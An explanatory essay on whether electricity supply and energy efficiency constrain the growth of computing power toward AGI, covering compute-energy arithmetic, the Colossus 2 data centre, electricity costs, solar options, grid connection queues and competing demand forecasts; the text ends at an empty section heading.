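# Power consumption and energy efficiency as limits on scaling computing power toward AGI

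## How power, efficiency and time determine the amount of computation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of human cognitive work, though forecasters define it in different ways. Developers have made AI systems more capable largely by using more computation, and every operation a computer performs takes some energy. Anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive must therefore judge whether electricity will limit how fast computation can grow, or whether developers can get enough of it by spending more money. A related disagreement is whether developers need more efficient hardware to reach AGI, or could reach it with inefficient hardware and improve efficiency later. Both disputes depend on simple arithmetic relating power, efficiency and time to the amount of computation.

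### Operations, joules and watts

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, uses computation at two stages. Training produces the model by adjusting its internal numbers using a vast body of text. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication, and its rate in operations per second (FLOP/s). "Compute" can mean either computation or the capacity to do it.

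Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes around 10²⁶ operations, and a single chatbot reply roughly 10¹⁴. One training run thus takes about as much arithmetic as a trillion replies. Before the final run, developers use several times as much compute on experiments and on models they never release.

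Power is the rate at which energy is used. Energy is measured in joules or watt-hours, and power in watts, with one watt equal to one joule per second. According to Ostrovsky, the final training of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The size of the power supply a site needs depends on both the total energy and the time over which it is used. Using the same energy in a tenth of the time would require ten times the power from a grid connection or gas turbines.

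Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule, which is equal to operations per second per watt. Its inverse is the energy per operation, usually measured in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A machine that performs a trillion operations per joule uses one picojoule per operation.

These quantities fit together in one identity:

**computation = power × operations per joule × time × utilisation**

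Power times time gives energy in joules, and energy times efficiency, in operations per joule, gives the number of operations. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a real workload achieves. It is always below one, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and some idle after faults.

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), units of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts a chip to H100e by dividing its peak rate for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that rate, but the higher number assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros, and to Epoch AI's knowledge most frontier training runs don't use it. A chip's peak rate usually halves when the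 numbers are twice as wide, so operation counts in different formats are not comparable. Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales* that real performance can differ from these specifications.

### A worked example

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the chips and shares them with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. SpaceX has disclosed both the chips and their power in a securities filing, so the estimate relies less than usual on satellite images of cooling fans. The filing lists about 110,000 Nvidia processors on 210 megawatts (MW), another 110,000 on 220 MW, and at least 220,000 more on over 400 MW, for a total of about 440,000 processors on roughly 830 MW. Each processor counts as about 2.53 H100e, based on the value for Nvidia's GB200 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Network switches and other equipment outside the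 servers add a further 14% to the power. The resulting totals match those in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) for August 2026, which are 1.112 million H100e and 946 MW.

The rest is multiplication and division:

- Peak rate: 1.112 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 2.20 × 10²¹ operations per second.
- Efficiency: 2.20 × 10²¹ ÷ 946 million watts = about 2.3 × 10¹² operations per joule, or 0.43 picojoules each.
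- Output over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation: about 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

The 40% utilisation is an assumption, and the total is proportional to it: 30% would give 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations and 50% would give 9.5 × 10²⁷. Both totals are much larger than the 10²⁶ operations of a recent training run, which the whole site could finish in about 32 hours at 40% utilisation. But three companies share the site, and a data centre of this size can run many jobs at once. At full rated power, the computing equipment would use about 2.3 terawatt-hours over the 100 days, about as much as 780,000 American households would use in that time at Ostrovsky's average of 29 kilowatt-hours a day.

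An H100 needs 1,453 watts, including its share of server and network equipment, so the site's 946 MW could power about 650,000 of them. The newer chips it has now provide 1.7 times as much compute as those H100s would, using the same power.

The four factors do not have equal room to grow. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer starting from 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5, and even half of that would be a very good result. A developer can also train for longer, but extending a run from 100 days to 200 only doubles the computation and delays the model by more than three months. Growth by factors of a hundred or a thousand therefore has to come almost entirely from power and operations per joule.

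The identity does not show which factor is scarce, however. Power times efficiency equals the number of chips times the rate at which each one computes. A developer that can buy only a limited number of chips needs only enough power to run them, while a developer with a fixed grid connection can use only as many chips as that connection can power. Much of the disagreement about AGI and energy is over which of these situations is typical.

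### Where the power goes inside a data centre

The 946 MW at Colossus 2 is IT power, the capacity that feeds the computing equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in electrical gear. The AI chips account for about 40% of facility power, by Epoch AI's calculation, which is based largely on Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. For every 100 watts that the AI chips draw at peak, a whole server draws 153, because it also contains ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Switches and management machines outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, to about 174 watts. Cooling and losses multiply it again by 1.4, to 244 watts.

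Applied to Colossus 2, the same ratios give four different efficiencies for one set of machines:

| Boundary | Power | Share of facility power | Operations per joule | Energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone | 542 MW | 41% | 4.1 × 10¹² | 0.25 pJ |
| Servers | 830 MW | 63% | 2.7 × 10¹² | 0.38 pJ |
| IT power | 946 MW | 71% | 2.3 × 10¹² | 0.43 pJ |
| Facility power | 1,324 MW | 100% | 1.7 × 10¹² | 0.60 pJ |

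The bottom row is the least certain because its overhead factor of 1.4 is Epoch's default for operators outside the big cloud companies, and the true overhead at Memphis may differ. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2.4, which is more than the gain from replacing H100s with the newer chips. Comparing two efficiency figures is therefore meaningful only if both use the same measurement boundary.

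Other published shares differ from Epoch's mostly because of cooling. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?*, discussing a report by the International Energy Agency, puts the chips' share at 50 to 60% of the energy in hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of companies such as Google and Amazon. Brookings, the Washington research institute, puts servers at about 60% of the electricity in data centres generally and around 75% in large ones built for AI. When Epoch assumes an overhead of 1.2 for the hyperscale companies instead of 1.4, the chips' share rises to 48% and the servers' to 73%. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, which would put the chips above 50%. Epoch's 40% for chips is therefore reasonable for a typical AI site at peak load but too low for the best-run sites.

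Companies seldom say whether their power figures cover only IT equipment or the whole facility. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of compute at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch interprets these figures as IT power but gives a 10% chance that they are facility power. It converts the later figure to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The range reflects this uncertainty, as well as uncertainty about rounding and which chips OpenAI had running by then.

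### How much AI power capacity exists

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips the main manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW). Epoch multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated maximum power, then by 2.5 to include the rest of the facility. The estimate therefore assumes that every chip runs at full power at once. It also includes chips that had left the factory but not yet reached a working data centre. Epoch estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then were in operation, which would lower the figure to perhaps 24 GW.

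A newer total has to be estimated from individual sites. Epoch AI now tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. It estimates that its database held 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026. If those sites also account for 46% of facility power, the world total is about 44 GW. This estimate is rough, because the 90% range for the share is 30% to 79%, which gives a total between 26 and 68 GW. The sites outside the database may also be older and use more power for the same compute, which would make 44 GW too low. The estimate is nearly double the 24 GW of a year earlier, which is broadly consistent with Uptime Institute's *Gen AI power consumption set to double in 2026* (2025).

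These figures are all capacities. Large AI sites typically use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so the world's AI data centres may be drawing about 27 to 35 GW.

The largest single sites have passed 1 GW of IT power. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November 2026, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle led with 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. By the end of the month, Epoch had raised its estimates for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100e, which put it back in first place with its efficiency unchanged at 2.3 × 10¹² operations per joule. Such rankings go out of date within weeks. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, Abilene rises from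 421 to 824 MW between 28 October and 1 November, because Epoch revised its estimate and new capacity came online. About 80% of the time, these IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three sites is less certain than their approximate size of a gigawatt each.

### Cost, delivery and delay

People who argue about whether power limits AI are often answering different questions, some about the price of electricity and others about how soon it will be available. Ostrovsky argues that energy costs little compared with hardware, so an operator who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. That may well be right, but electricity can be cheap per kilowatt-hour and still be unavailable for three years. The same guide describes AI companies that could not get grid connections fast enough and turned to generating power from gas on their own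 sites. The company behind Colossus 2 put its turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) calls power "a key constraint" for AI data centres. Six weeks later, four Epoch researchers published a newsletter that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises as saying power is less of a bottleneck than readers think. Both can be true if power constrains where and how a company builds without much slowing the industry as a whole.

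How urgently a developer needs efficient chips depends on whether its power supply is limited. With power to spare, it could run inefficient chips and lose little except money. If its power supply is fixed, it can do more computation in a given time only by performing more operations per joule, however cheap electricity is.

There are four main views on these questions. The first is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI and supply will follow demand, so forecasters can leave power out and lose little accuracy. The second is that grid capacity, turbine production and permitting expand more slowly than demand for compute, so electricity supply will determine how fast computing power grows. The third, the deferral argument, is that developers should reach AGI first, however much energy that takes, and improve efficiency afterwards, perhaps with AGI's help. The fourth is that efficiency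 improvements can't wait, because a chip can shed only so much heat, and hardware that does more operations per second has to use less energy on each.

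## The view that electricity is a small cost and supply will follow demand

Some people think forecasters can leave power out because electricity is a minor running cost for an AI company. Most of the company's money goes to chips, which lose their value within a few years. They argue that a company that can afford the chips can outbid almost any other customer for power, and that high bids should bring new supply.

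In December 2025, four Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain, took this side in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* The essay appeared in Epoch's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' opinions and not necessarily Epoch's. Epoch's earlier work had leaned the other way. Its August 2024 report, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, concluded that power would probably be the first limit developers hit, ahead of chip manufacturing. In 2025 Epoch still expected companies to find the chips and capital for the largest supercomputers but possibly not the power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. By July 2026, Ostrovsky was writing in Epoch's energy guide that American supply would probably keep up with data centres.

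### Flat generation and flat demand

American electricity output barely grew for many years, which is a common reason for doubting the country's supply. Ostrovsky replies that demand barely grew either, arguing that if customers had wanted more electricity than power companies could produce, they would have bid the price up. After inflation, the average price has stayed between roughly 15 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2000. Richter (2026), in *WHOOSH Goes Demand for Electricity. US Power Generation by Source in 2025*, explains that demand stood still between 2007 and 2021 because Americans bought more efficient lights, appliances and industrial machinery and insulated their buildings, so a growing economy ran on about the same amount of electricity.

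Output has since started to rise. Richter, using government data, reports that it grew 3.0% in 2025 to a record 4,528 terawatt-hours, an increase of 132 terawatt-hours, or 15 GW averaged over the year. Power companies have met the new demand with record amounts of renewable capacity, mostly solar and batteries, according to Apricitas' *America's Electricity Gap*.

Growth of 15 GW a year shows that supply is responding to demand, but AI alone could absorb it. Ostrovsky estimates that American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. At the 60 to 80% average use typical of large sites, they would draw 60 to 80 GW. Even after subtracting what they already draw, meeting that demand would take several years of growth at the 2025 pace, with little left for other users. Prices have also begun to rise in some places. Wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic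 and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some industry observers blame the regional grid operator's forecasts instead, and Ostrovsky notes that prices in Texas, which also has many new data centres, rose much less. The long flat period is good evidence that no shortage was holding output back, but it gives little indication of how fast output can grow now that demand has returned.

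### The electricity bill at Colossus 2

The claim about cost is easier to check. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for the 946 MW of IT power in the worked example above. Assuming that investment lasts four years, a 100-day run uses up about $2.45 billion of it. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the computing equipment's 2.27 terawatt-hours would cost about $136 million, or roughly 6% of the run's share of the capital cost.

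Cooling and electrical losses raise the site's consumption to about 3.18 terawatt-hours, assuming Epoch's default overhead factor of 1.4. The table shows the electricity bill with and without these losses at three prices, in dollars and as a percentage of the $2.45 billion.

| Price per kWh | IT power only (946 MW) | Whole facility (1,324 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cents | $136 million (6%) | $191 million (8%) |
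| 10 cents | $227 million (9%) | $318 million (13%) |
| 18 cents | $409 million (17%) | $572 million (23%) |

Tripling the price of electricity would noticeably raise the cost of the run but would not make it unaffordable. The price would have to reach about 77 cents per kilowatt-hour, 13 times the assumed rate, for the whole facility's electricity to cost as much as the capital.

At 6 cents, the facility's electricity adds about 6% to the capital cost if the hardware lasts three years, and about 12% if it lasts six. Operators who keep old chips running therefore have more reason to care about the price of power. The table overstates electricity's share of the total because it assumes full power around the clock, which few sites reach, and leaves out staff, maintenance and interest.

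Published estimates vary partly because they measure different things. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, 2025) puts power generation at about 7% of a data centre's cost. That figure covers the power plant, not the electricity bill, so adding it to the percentages in the table would count the same expense twice. It fits well with the prices in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), which reports that the smaller gas turbines data centres install on site cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt. This is 6 to 7% of the capital cost of Colossus 2, which is roughly $27,000 per kilowatt of facility power. According to The Information, the consulting firm McKinsey expects the world to spend $6.7 trillion on AI and cloud computing from 2025 through 2030, including $4.4 trillion on chips, servers and storage.

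Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) assumes a much higher share, 25% of spending, to convert $8 billion of spending into 20 terawatt-hours at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At Colossus 2, electricity would have to cost about 26 cents per kilowatt-hour to make up a quarter of combined capital and power costs. For a new site full of expensive chips, a share between 5 and 15% looks much more likely.

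### What a chip buyer would pay for speed

If power is a small expense, a buyer can pay well above the usual price to get it sooner. Patel and Dean use gas turbines as an example. The three largest manufacturers expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines with roughly 100 GW of capacity, while investing about $5 billion a year across all their businesses. AI companies could offer $200 billion for the same turbines. The extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of the manufacturers' investment at that rate, and it would raise power generation from 7% to about 14% of a data centre's cost. The manufacturers have reason to hesitate, because they expanded in the early 2000s for a boom in electricity demand that collapsed, and the excess capacity nearly bankrupted them. Patel and Dean argue that a large enough premium would repay a new factory within a few years, so its owner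 would not need to believe in decades of AI growth.

The cost of waiting explains why anyone would make such an offer. Colossus 2 uses up about $24.5 million of capital a day whether or not its chips are running, compared with $1.9 million of electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Paying triple for power for a year would cost an extra $1.4 billion, about the same as leaving the finished site idle for 57 days. An operator with chips already installed should therefore accept the tripled price if that lets the site start two months earlier.

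Pandey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by looking at revenue. They estimate that an AI cloud business earns $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 400 MW site six months early brings in $2 to $2.4 billion. They also find that companies are buying on-site power even though it often costs much more than grid power, which is better evidence of willingness to pay than a revenue estimate.

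Technology companies are also seeking power through long-term contracts. They signed around 40% of all corporate renewable-power contracts in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Conditional deals between data-centre operators and developers of small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW. However, Pandey and colleagues do not expect such plants to add much new power within about three years, which is roughly the working life of a chip according to Patel and Dean.

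### Solar panels and batteries

Some people who hold this view go further and argue that a developer needs neither a turbine nor a grid connection, because anyone can buy solar panels and batteries. They assume a chip that costs $20,000 and draws 1 kilowatt. Panels in Texas produce about 20% of their rated output on average, so the chip needs 5 kilowatts of panels, which cost $500 at 10 cents a watt. It also needs 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries to run overnight, which cost $3,600 at $200 per kilowatt-hour. The panels and batteries together cost $4,100, about a fifth of the price of the chip.

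Every input is on the optimistic side:

- An H100 needs about 2 kilowatts once its share of servers, networking and cooling is included. The newer chips at Colossus 2 need about 1.2 kilowatts for the same compute.
- Five kilowatts of panels match the chip's consumption only on a yearly average, with nothing to spare for battery losses or short winter days.
- Eighteen hours of storage would not last through a day of heavy cloud.
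- Ten cents a watt buys a panel, without the land, mounting, wiring or labour.

*How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* (Vernon, 2024) gives a fuller estimate. It describes solar systems for a 100 MW data centre, with backup generators supplying 1% of the year's electricity. Each kilowatt of data centre needs 5.3 kilowatts of panels in Yuma, Arizona, but 8.5 in San Antonio, Texas. The Yuma system costs about $7,000 per kilowatt of data centre after a US tax credit. If the credit was worth 30%, the full price is about $10,000, more than double the simple estimate.

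The conclusion still holds after this correction, at least in sunny places. Seven thousand dollars is about a quarter of the capital invested per kilowatt at Colossus 2, and a solar farm can outlast several generations of chips. Spread over 20 years, the $7,000 comes to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour without interest, or about 8 cents with 8% interest, before upkeep and replacement batteries. Both prices are well below the highest one in the table.

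Land, labour and weather are harder to dismiss. Patel and Dean estimate that a 1 GW data centre running on solar alone would need 20,000 acres of panels and 30,000 people to install them. They add that Vernon's alternative, fixed panels packed closely together, might need only 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. A site that runs all year also has to get through winter, and *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes doing so with hydrogen stored in underground salt caverns. Most developers would probably burn gas instead. pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024) reports that researchers from the firms Paces, Scale Microgrids and Stripe found enough suitable land in the American southwest for 1,200 GW of off-grid systems. But the systems they judged economically viable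 for an ordinary buyer got only 44% of their energy from the sun, though solar shares of up to 90% made sense for customers willing to pay for lower emissions.

### Whether money can buy a delivery date

Because electricity is a small share of cost, its price will not stop a buyer, but the buyer may still be unable to get power by a given date. In the short run, factories can deliver only so many turbines and transformers, and a higher bid mostly decides who gets them. One AI company can outbid a steel mill, but AI companies as a group are largely bidding against each other, and all of them have expensive chips waiting. They also need permits, which are not for sale. Pandey and colleagues report that an air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more, even in Texas.

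Many people who regard power as the main constraint accept that electricity is a small cost. CSIS, a Washington think tank, treats the speed of getting power as far more important than its price in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. *Why American data centers can't plug in*, published in Works in Progress, argues that the country has no energy shortage as such and that the difficulty is connecting new sites. Patel and Dean, though confident about supply, also rank lead times first and the cost of electricity last among the criteria for choosing an energy source.

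Defenders of the first view answer that companies can also spend money to avoid the wait. Ostrovsky expects them to build their own gas generation, cut consumption during the grid's peak hours, or split a training run among several sites. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), drawing on a Duke University report, estimates that American grids could connect roughly 100 GW of capacity in the near term without new power plants or lines. Patel and Dean use a lower Duke figure of 76 GW, which applies if data centres cut their load for about 22 hours a year. They calculate that this would cover growth only from 2026 to 2028 if AI expands very quickly. Companies' projects for on-site power are of a similar size, but they remain plans. The research firm Cleanview counted 59 data centres, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW, with plans to generate their own electricity. Axios' *Cracks appear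 in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that local opposition and doubts about reliability now threaten some of the largest.

The record so far supports this answer, since the power capacity of the world's AI data centres nearly doubled in the past year despite the delays. For forecasting, though, the length of the delay matters less than whether it is growing. Suppose developers plan to double their compute every year and every site opens six months late. Compute still doubles every year, and a forecast that ignores power is always six months too early. If the delay instead grows by three months each year, doubling takes 16 months, and the error is larger for dates further ahead. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues found that lead times were increasing for every type of on-site generator they examined.

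## The view that electricity supply sets the limit

The opposite view starts from the lengthening lead times for electricity supply. Its supporters argue that developers want to double their computing power every year or so, while power lines, substations and power plants take several years to build, so developers will eventually have to wait for the electricity to run their chips.

In a 2025 paper funded by OpenAI, CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. It measures the constraint by "speed-to-power", the time a site waits for the electricity its chips need. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait had reached up to seven years. CSIS considered access to the best chips a lesser constraint, because the biggest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already owned. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, another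 CSIS paper, goes further and proposes that AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole computing system. That is close to the identity in the first section, but it assumes that power is the scarce factor, and extra power adds nothing if chips are scarcer.

A 2024 calculation assumed that American data centres would install five million H100s a year for three years, each needing 2 kilowatts including overheads. They would then need 30 GW by the end of 2026, or 6% of the country's average output of about 500 GW. Since a gas plant takes two or three years to build, construction would have had to start almost at once. Sceptics replied that the country's generating capacity is more than twice its average output, because it has to meet peak demand. The demand forecast held up well. The world's AI chips needed about 30 GW by the end of 2025, a year earlier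 than forecast, though not all of them were in the United States. There is less evidence of the predicted electricity shortage, since most of those chips were running.

Works in Progress argues that the main obstacle is the procedure for connecting new sites and power plants to the grid. If so, regulators could change that procedure much faster than anyone could build a hundred power plants.

### How a large site gets connected

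A developer first applies to the local utility, naming a site, a number of megawatts and a date. This step is quicker than the ones that follow. It has also been cheap, so a developer comparing locations could apply for the same project in several places. Many grid operators now ask for bigger deposits, proof that the applicant has land to build on, and a list of any duplicate requests.

Engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid at its busiest hour and look for lines and substations that would overload. The utility estimates the cost of fixing them, and the developer decides whether to go on. A second study covers the physical connection and its cost. The best figures on timing come from the separate but similar queue for power plants, where agreements signed in 2023 came a median of 34 months after the request. Some of that time goes to repeated work. Engineers assume in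 each study that the applicants ahead will pay for their own upgrades, so when one drops out, they may have to redo the studies behind it. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a restudy raised a wind farm's bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

The utility starts building only after the agreement is signed. The median power plant waited 55 months for its connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. Subtracting the 34 months of paperwork leaves about 21 months for construction, though the two medians cover different projects. New high-voltage lines can take much longer if a state objects to the route.

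The site also needs transformers, which lower a transmission line's voltage to a level the buildings can use, and switchgear, the heavy switches that isolate a fault. CSIS lists both as in short supply. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and a buyer may wait two years or more. A developer can order before the studies finish, but risks owning expensive equipment for a site that never gets approval.

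Finally, the utility or grid operator must be confident that power plants can meet the region's peak demand with the new customer included. If existing plants can't, someone must build another. CSIS found that a gas plant can be built in as little as a year, but that turbine makers had such long backlogs in 2025 that a plant ordered then would probably not run until 2030 or later.

These steps partly overlap, so the total wait is shorter than the sum of their lengths. A company can shorten some of them by paying for the upgrades, ordering equipment early, or buying a site that already has a connection. It generally can't buy a better place in the queue, because regulators made the queue first-come, first-served and nearly free in the early 2000s, when the grid had capacity to spare. Three large grid operators have proposed letting the most useful power plants jump ahead, chosen by an administrative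 score. Works in Progress argues for auctions instead, which would let AI companies pay to move faster. Until auctions are adopted, the first view's assumption that a rich buyer can outbid everyone else does not hold at this stage of the process.

### Covering the peak

American output grew by 15 GW on average in 2025, which the first view counts as supply responding. Supporters of the second view reply that a grid operator plans for the worst hour of the year, and that much of the new capacity can't be relied on then. PJM, which runs the country's largest grid, between Chicago, New Jersey and North Carolina, gives each type of plant a rating for how much of its capacity will probably be available when supplies are tight. CSIS quotes the ratings, and dividing one by each of them gives the capacity needed to support a gigawatt of new demand:

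| Type of plant | Share of capacity PJM counts | Needed for 1 GW of peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 1.1 GW |
| Coal | 84% | 1.2 GW |
| Gas | 78% | 1.3 GW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 2.9 GW |
| Solar | 13% | 7.7 GW |

On these ratings, the 30 GW of solar and 5 GW of wind that American developers added in 2024 would support less than 6 GW of new peak demand. CSIS applied the same method to the whole country and found that dependable capacity had stagnated since 2010 and might have fallen, although total capacity had grown by 172 GW. The calculation is rough, because other grids rate solar differently and batteries can move midday power to the evening. But it explains how grid operators can warn of thin reserves while the country produces record amounts of electricity.

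PJM's experience in 2025 is the clearest evidence of a shortage. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants in advance for a promise to be available, and that year it could not buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand. Electricity suppliers in its area paid $14.7 billion for such promises, up from $2.2 billion the year before. The shortfall leaves a smaller margin for a heat wave or a broken plant, but it does not mean there will be blackouts, and the demand forecast may be too high. The shortage was also partly due to delays in connecting new projects. Works in Progress reports that many gigawatts of renewable projects had waited five years or more to join PJM's grid, and that connecting 30% of them would have cut the auction's cost by 63%. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, also forecasts too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

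The possible shortage is limited to a small number of hours. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its load at peak times does not need a new power plant, so the case for a shortage is strongest if operators insist on full power all year.

### Nineteen per cent against two

The most quoted recent comparison comes from the insurance broker Howden. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that power supplied to American data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. Compounded over 25 years, 19% would mean 77-fold growth. Since data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, their share in 2000 would have been only about 0.1%, which looks too low during the dot-com boom. The rate fits recent years much better, since it implies a share of 1.7% in 2018,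 and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory put data centres' share of electricity use that year at 1.9%.

Data centres started small, so growing ten times as fast as the grid does not by itself create a shortage. At a 5% share, growth of 19% adds demand equal to about 1% of the grid in a year, half of what the grid adds. If both rates continue, the share reaches nearly 11% in 2030, and from about then data centres alone would absorb all the grid's growth, leaving none for electric cars, factories or heating. On Howden's numbers, the squeeze is therefore mostly still to come, and it depends on the grid continuing to grow by only 2% a year. The country has added capacity faster before. CSIS notes that developers built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, which at PJM's rating would support about 34 GW of new peak demand a year.

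Howden also calculates that, to keep their share of the grid at 5% through 2030, data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power elsewhere, or roughly 110 GW. The firm thinks this is unlikely. The two figures imply total demand of about 190 GW in 2030. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects almost the same demand, 194 GW, but in 2035. BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 had been 106 GW seven months earlier and about 78 GW in April 2025.

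In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, in a scenario based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). CSIS had expected new American sites alone to use more than 800. The CSIS figure looks high even for the 80 GW of sites it is based on, which would use only 700 terawatt-hours a year at full power, and 420 to 560 at the 60 to 80% typical of large AI sites. Cooling could explain some of the difference if the 80 GW excludes it.

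The IEA also follows 93 large AI sites by satellite. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) puts their combined projected capacity at around 50 GW, roughly the peak demand of Great Britain. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have far less facility power, 20 GW, because the IEA figure is a projection. *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak if all were built. It also reports that the capacity of AI data centres has grown tenfold in two years, which fits poorly with the view that electricity supply sets the limit.

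### Applications that never become data centres

Some applicants for a grid connection will never build anything. In October 2025, ERCOT had connection requests for data centres totalling 143.5 GW, while the highest demand it had ever served was 85.9 GW. Developers have withdrawn 72% of their connection requests on American grids since 2000. Most of those requests were for power plants, but data-centre developers have similar motives, since a speculator can request power before finding a customer.

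BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) reports that an Ohio utility's list of prospective demand shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW after the utility required large customers to commit money. This was in effect a test of how much of the demand was speculative, although some of the missing 17 GW may have been real projects that moved to a cheaper state. If the Texas list shrank in the same proportion, about 62 GW would remain, or about 40 GW if developers withdrew 72% of it. Either amount would be a very large addition to a grid with a record peak of 86 GW, so removing speculative requests would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

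The estimates in circulation differ a great deal in how exposed they are to this error:

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's queue, in Works in Progress | 143.5 GW in Texas | Every data centre asking to connect |
| Howden, in Arshad | About 190 GW in the US by 2030 (implied) | Past growth, continued |
| SemiAnalysis, in CSIS | Over 80 GW in the US by 2030 | Individual sites in development |
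| IEA, in Morales | About 50 GW worldwide | 93 sites, at projected size |

The global total of projects waiting for grid connections can also be misleading, because it combines solar farms and batteries, which would supply power, with data centres, which would use it. The IEA puts this total at more than 2,500 GW, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*.

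Forecasters who predict a shortage have a fair answer to the charge that they count projects that will never be built. SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose data CSIS uses, tracks chip production, chip orders and individual building projects, all of which are harder to inflate than requests to utilities for power. The IEA monitors construction by satellite. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* acknowledges that not all planned projects will be completed, but finds that those going ahead are doing so quickly.

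Forecasts of a national gap between electricity supply and demand deserve less trust than forecasts of demand, because the gap is the difference between two uncertain numbers and a modest error in either changes it a lot. POWER Magazine's *AI's Obstacle* (2026), a contributed article on how generators and batteries are filling the gap, warns that data-centre demand could exceed American grid supply by more than 50 GW by 2030. If data centres needed 150 GW and the grid could supply 100 GW, demand one-sixth lower would halve the shortfall. BloombergNEF raised its forecast by far more than a sixth in seven months.

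No one will ever measure such a gap directly, because a utility that lacks capacity refuses or postpones the connection. The shortage instead leads to idle chips, cancelled orders or on-site gas turbines. Idle chips are the easiest of these to look for. Epoch AI's figures suggest that about a fifth of the AI computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet in operation. If the stock doubles each year, that corresponds to a lag of about four months between sale and operation, and shipping and installation could account for much of that. Most chips were therefore not idle for lack of power, even if some companies had this problem in 2025.

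Supporters of this view can reply that buyers plan ahead. A company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips, so the shortage doesn't leave unused chips in its warehouse. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Settling this would require knowing how many chips companies would have ordered with unlimited power, and whether the chip factories could have made them.

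### New rules and local opposition

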